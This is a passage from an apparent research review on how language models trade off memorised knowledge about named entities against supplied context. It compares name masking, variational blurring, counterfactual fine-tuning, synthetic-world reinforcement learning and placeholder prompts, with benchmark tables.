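| Names masked | 63.6 → 61.7 | 71.4 → 71.4 | 53.2 → 40.2 |
| Names swapped | 66.6 → 60.3 | 74.3 → 72.9 | 56.2 → 46.7 |
| Variational method | 70.4 → 66.5 | 75.4 → 74.8 | 61.2 → 58.7 |

Masking and plain swapping lowered scores even on the test with replaced names, where they should have raised them. A model needs some information from a name, and these methods may remove too much of it. The scores in this table are not comparable with those from DREB, because DREB uses replacement names that give the model little help.

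### Blurring the names

The variational method keeps part of each name and blurs the rest. Let $x$ be the model's representation of a word. If the word is part of a name, the method calculates an average $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, draws a random representation $z$ from that range, and mixes it with the original:

$$z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon, \qquad x' = (1-\beta)\,x + \beta z,$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\beta$, here a mixing weight, is 0.5. Other words stay as they are. The training also penalises the model if the range for a name differs from a standard range that is the same for all names. Keeping something distinctive about a name therefore has a cost, and the model should do so only if it helps to identify the relation.

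On TACRED, this lowered LUKE's score by 0.7 points with the original names and raised it by 2.7 with replaced ones. RoBERTa's score rose more, from 61.5 to 67.2. The 1.4-point gain on financial text is uncertain, because the scores varied by about as much between training runs.

Mensah and colleagues interpret a large spread as a sign that the model is relying more on context. On the 10% of financial sentences with the largest spread, the score with replaced names was 54.6, compared with 74.0 overall. A model that relies less on the name may still be unable to work out the answer from the rest of the sentence. Mensah and colleagues tested only BERT-style models and note that the method does not extend easily to large language models that generate text.

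### Training on text that contradicts memory

Training on swapped names mainly prepares a model for new names, and a more direct way to prepare it for changed facts is to train it on text that contradicts what it has stored. *Establishing Knowledge Preference in Language Models* (2024) sets an order of priority, with the user's instructions first, the supplied text second and memory last. To teach the model to put instructions first, it uses questions with a false assumption that conflicts with a retrieved passage. One might ask which country a company would be based in if it had moved to Lyon, while the passage gives its real location. GPT-4o wrote most of these questions.

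Such training can make a model rely too much on the context. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on false assumptions quickly had this effect in an artificial setting. The model never did well on questions where the false assumption was irrelevant, although these were as common in its training data as questions where it was relevant. Mixing false assumptions into pretraining gave good accuracy on both kinds of question. A developer who wants a model to follow a contract but still recognise when a document is irrelevant may therefore need to start training for this before fine-tuning.

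Training a text predictor to be an assistant does not reliably solve the problem either. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compared models from three families before and after this training. When a short statement replaced the true fact with a false one, the assistant versions followed it less often in all three families. Both versions followed a coherent false passage 88% to 100% of the time, with almost no difference between them. Rejecting a bare false statement may be sensible, so the result does not show that assistants ignore good evidence.

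### Practice in invented worlds

A newer approach trains models on questions about invented people, so memorised facts cannot help. Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*, used software to generate small worlds of 25 people, with an article about each person. A typical question asks for the nephew of the friend of the person who likes birdwatching. The model receives all the articles and tries several answers, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to the right ones.

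Training on these worlds raised a 600-million-parameter Qwen3 model's scores on five reading benchmarks by 56% to 131% relative to its original scores. One of them, CofCA, uses passages rewritten to remove facts a model might have memorised, so the benefit was not limited to familiar facts. Learning the answer format accounted for part of one other model's improvement, but for none of the Qwen3 models' improvement.

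Training models to copy worked solutions was less effective than reinforcement learning. Kabra and colleagues compared the two using generated mathematics problems that came with worked solutions. The smaller Qwen3 model's score on HotpotQA rose from 35.7 to 40.0 after copying and to 47.9 after reinforcement learning. The larger model's score fell from 59.4 to 57.6 after copying but rose to 66.6 after reinforcement learning.

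Later in 2026, Kabra, Selvam and colleagues (2026), in *PhantomEnvironments*, made the task harder by having models search for the articles. They trained four models on about 55,000 questions and tested them on SynthWorlds, which pairs real documents with invented versions. The table shows F1 with real and then invented names:

| Model | Before training | Gap | After training | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
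| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.7 → 9.9 | 7.8 | 34.6 → 34.2 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.6 → 15.6 | 8.0 | 39.1 → 40.6 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.6 → 3.8 | 4.8 | 30.8 → 27.0 | 3.8 |
| Phi-4-mini | 17.3 → 10.3 | 7.0 | 26.7 → 18.3 | 8.4 |

The familiarity gap almost disappeared for the two Qwen models but not for Llama or Phi, although all four improved greatly with invented names. Training Qwen2.5-3B on the same number of real questions widened its gap to 11 points. The model did better on three older Wikipedia-based benchmarks after training on real questions, averaging 56.7 compared with 52.2 after training in the invented world.

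The Qwen models may have become better at searching without becoming less inclined to use memory. They learned to search more often for harder questions, and the original SynthWorlds study found no disadvantage for invented names once models had all the documents they needed. Either change would help someone asking about a new company. Neither study tested whether the trained models follow a document that contradicts a well-known fact about a real entity. The largest model in the search study had only about 7 billion weights.

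### Changing the prompt

Developers who cannot retrain a model can replace names with placeholders in the prompt. In the entailment tests by McKenna and colleagues, this helped when the model's belief about the conclusion pointed to the wrong answer and hurt when it pointed to the right one. The table gives scores on the same 0-to-100 scale as before, first with the original names and then with placeholders:

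| Model | Belief gives right answer | Belief gives wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 → 52.1 | 8.1 → 34.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 → 67.1 | 10.8 → 18.8 |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1 → 58.1 | 31.5 → 46.6 |

Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often a model's belief is misleading. On the mixed set of items used to choose prompts, placeholders raised LLaMA's score from 30.0 to 34.6 but lowered GPT-3.5's from 49.2 to 39.8 and PaLM's from 60.9 to 48.1. On the longer sentences of RTE-1, placeholders did not help LLaMA even when its belief was wrong, and its score fell from 37.4 to 30.4. Placeholders can also remove information a task needs, as masking did with the earnings calls.

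A simpler approach is to instruct the model to ignore whether the statements are true. McKenna and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5, also telling it that the statements were hypothetical. With random premises, it wrongly accepted 39.0% of the conclusions it classed as true, down from 41.3%, and 17.6% of other conclusions, down from 18.8%. It was still 2.2 times as likely to accept a conclusion it classed as true, so the instruction slightly lowered both error rates without reducing the bias.

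Newer models respond more strongly to instructions about which source to use, as GPT-5.1 did in Lai and Huang's tests with false news passages. Giving priority to a named source may be easier for a model than acting as if it had never learned something. But an instruction to trust the passage works just as well when the passage is wrong or out of date.

Mensah and colleagues mention several more elaborate prompting methods from 2023 and 2024. One uses a language model to find entities similar to the one in the question, then uses them to reduce the influence of the original name. Another presents the passage as someone's opinion and adds solved examples that contradict known facts, which can make a model more faithful to the text. These methods need no retraining, but results from models of that period may not apply to current ones.

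Researchers can also adjust a model's attention heads as it answers. This requires access to the weights. The heads that favour the context also vary with the kind of text, so an adjustment chosen on short test items could make the model less faithful to a real document.
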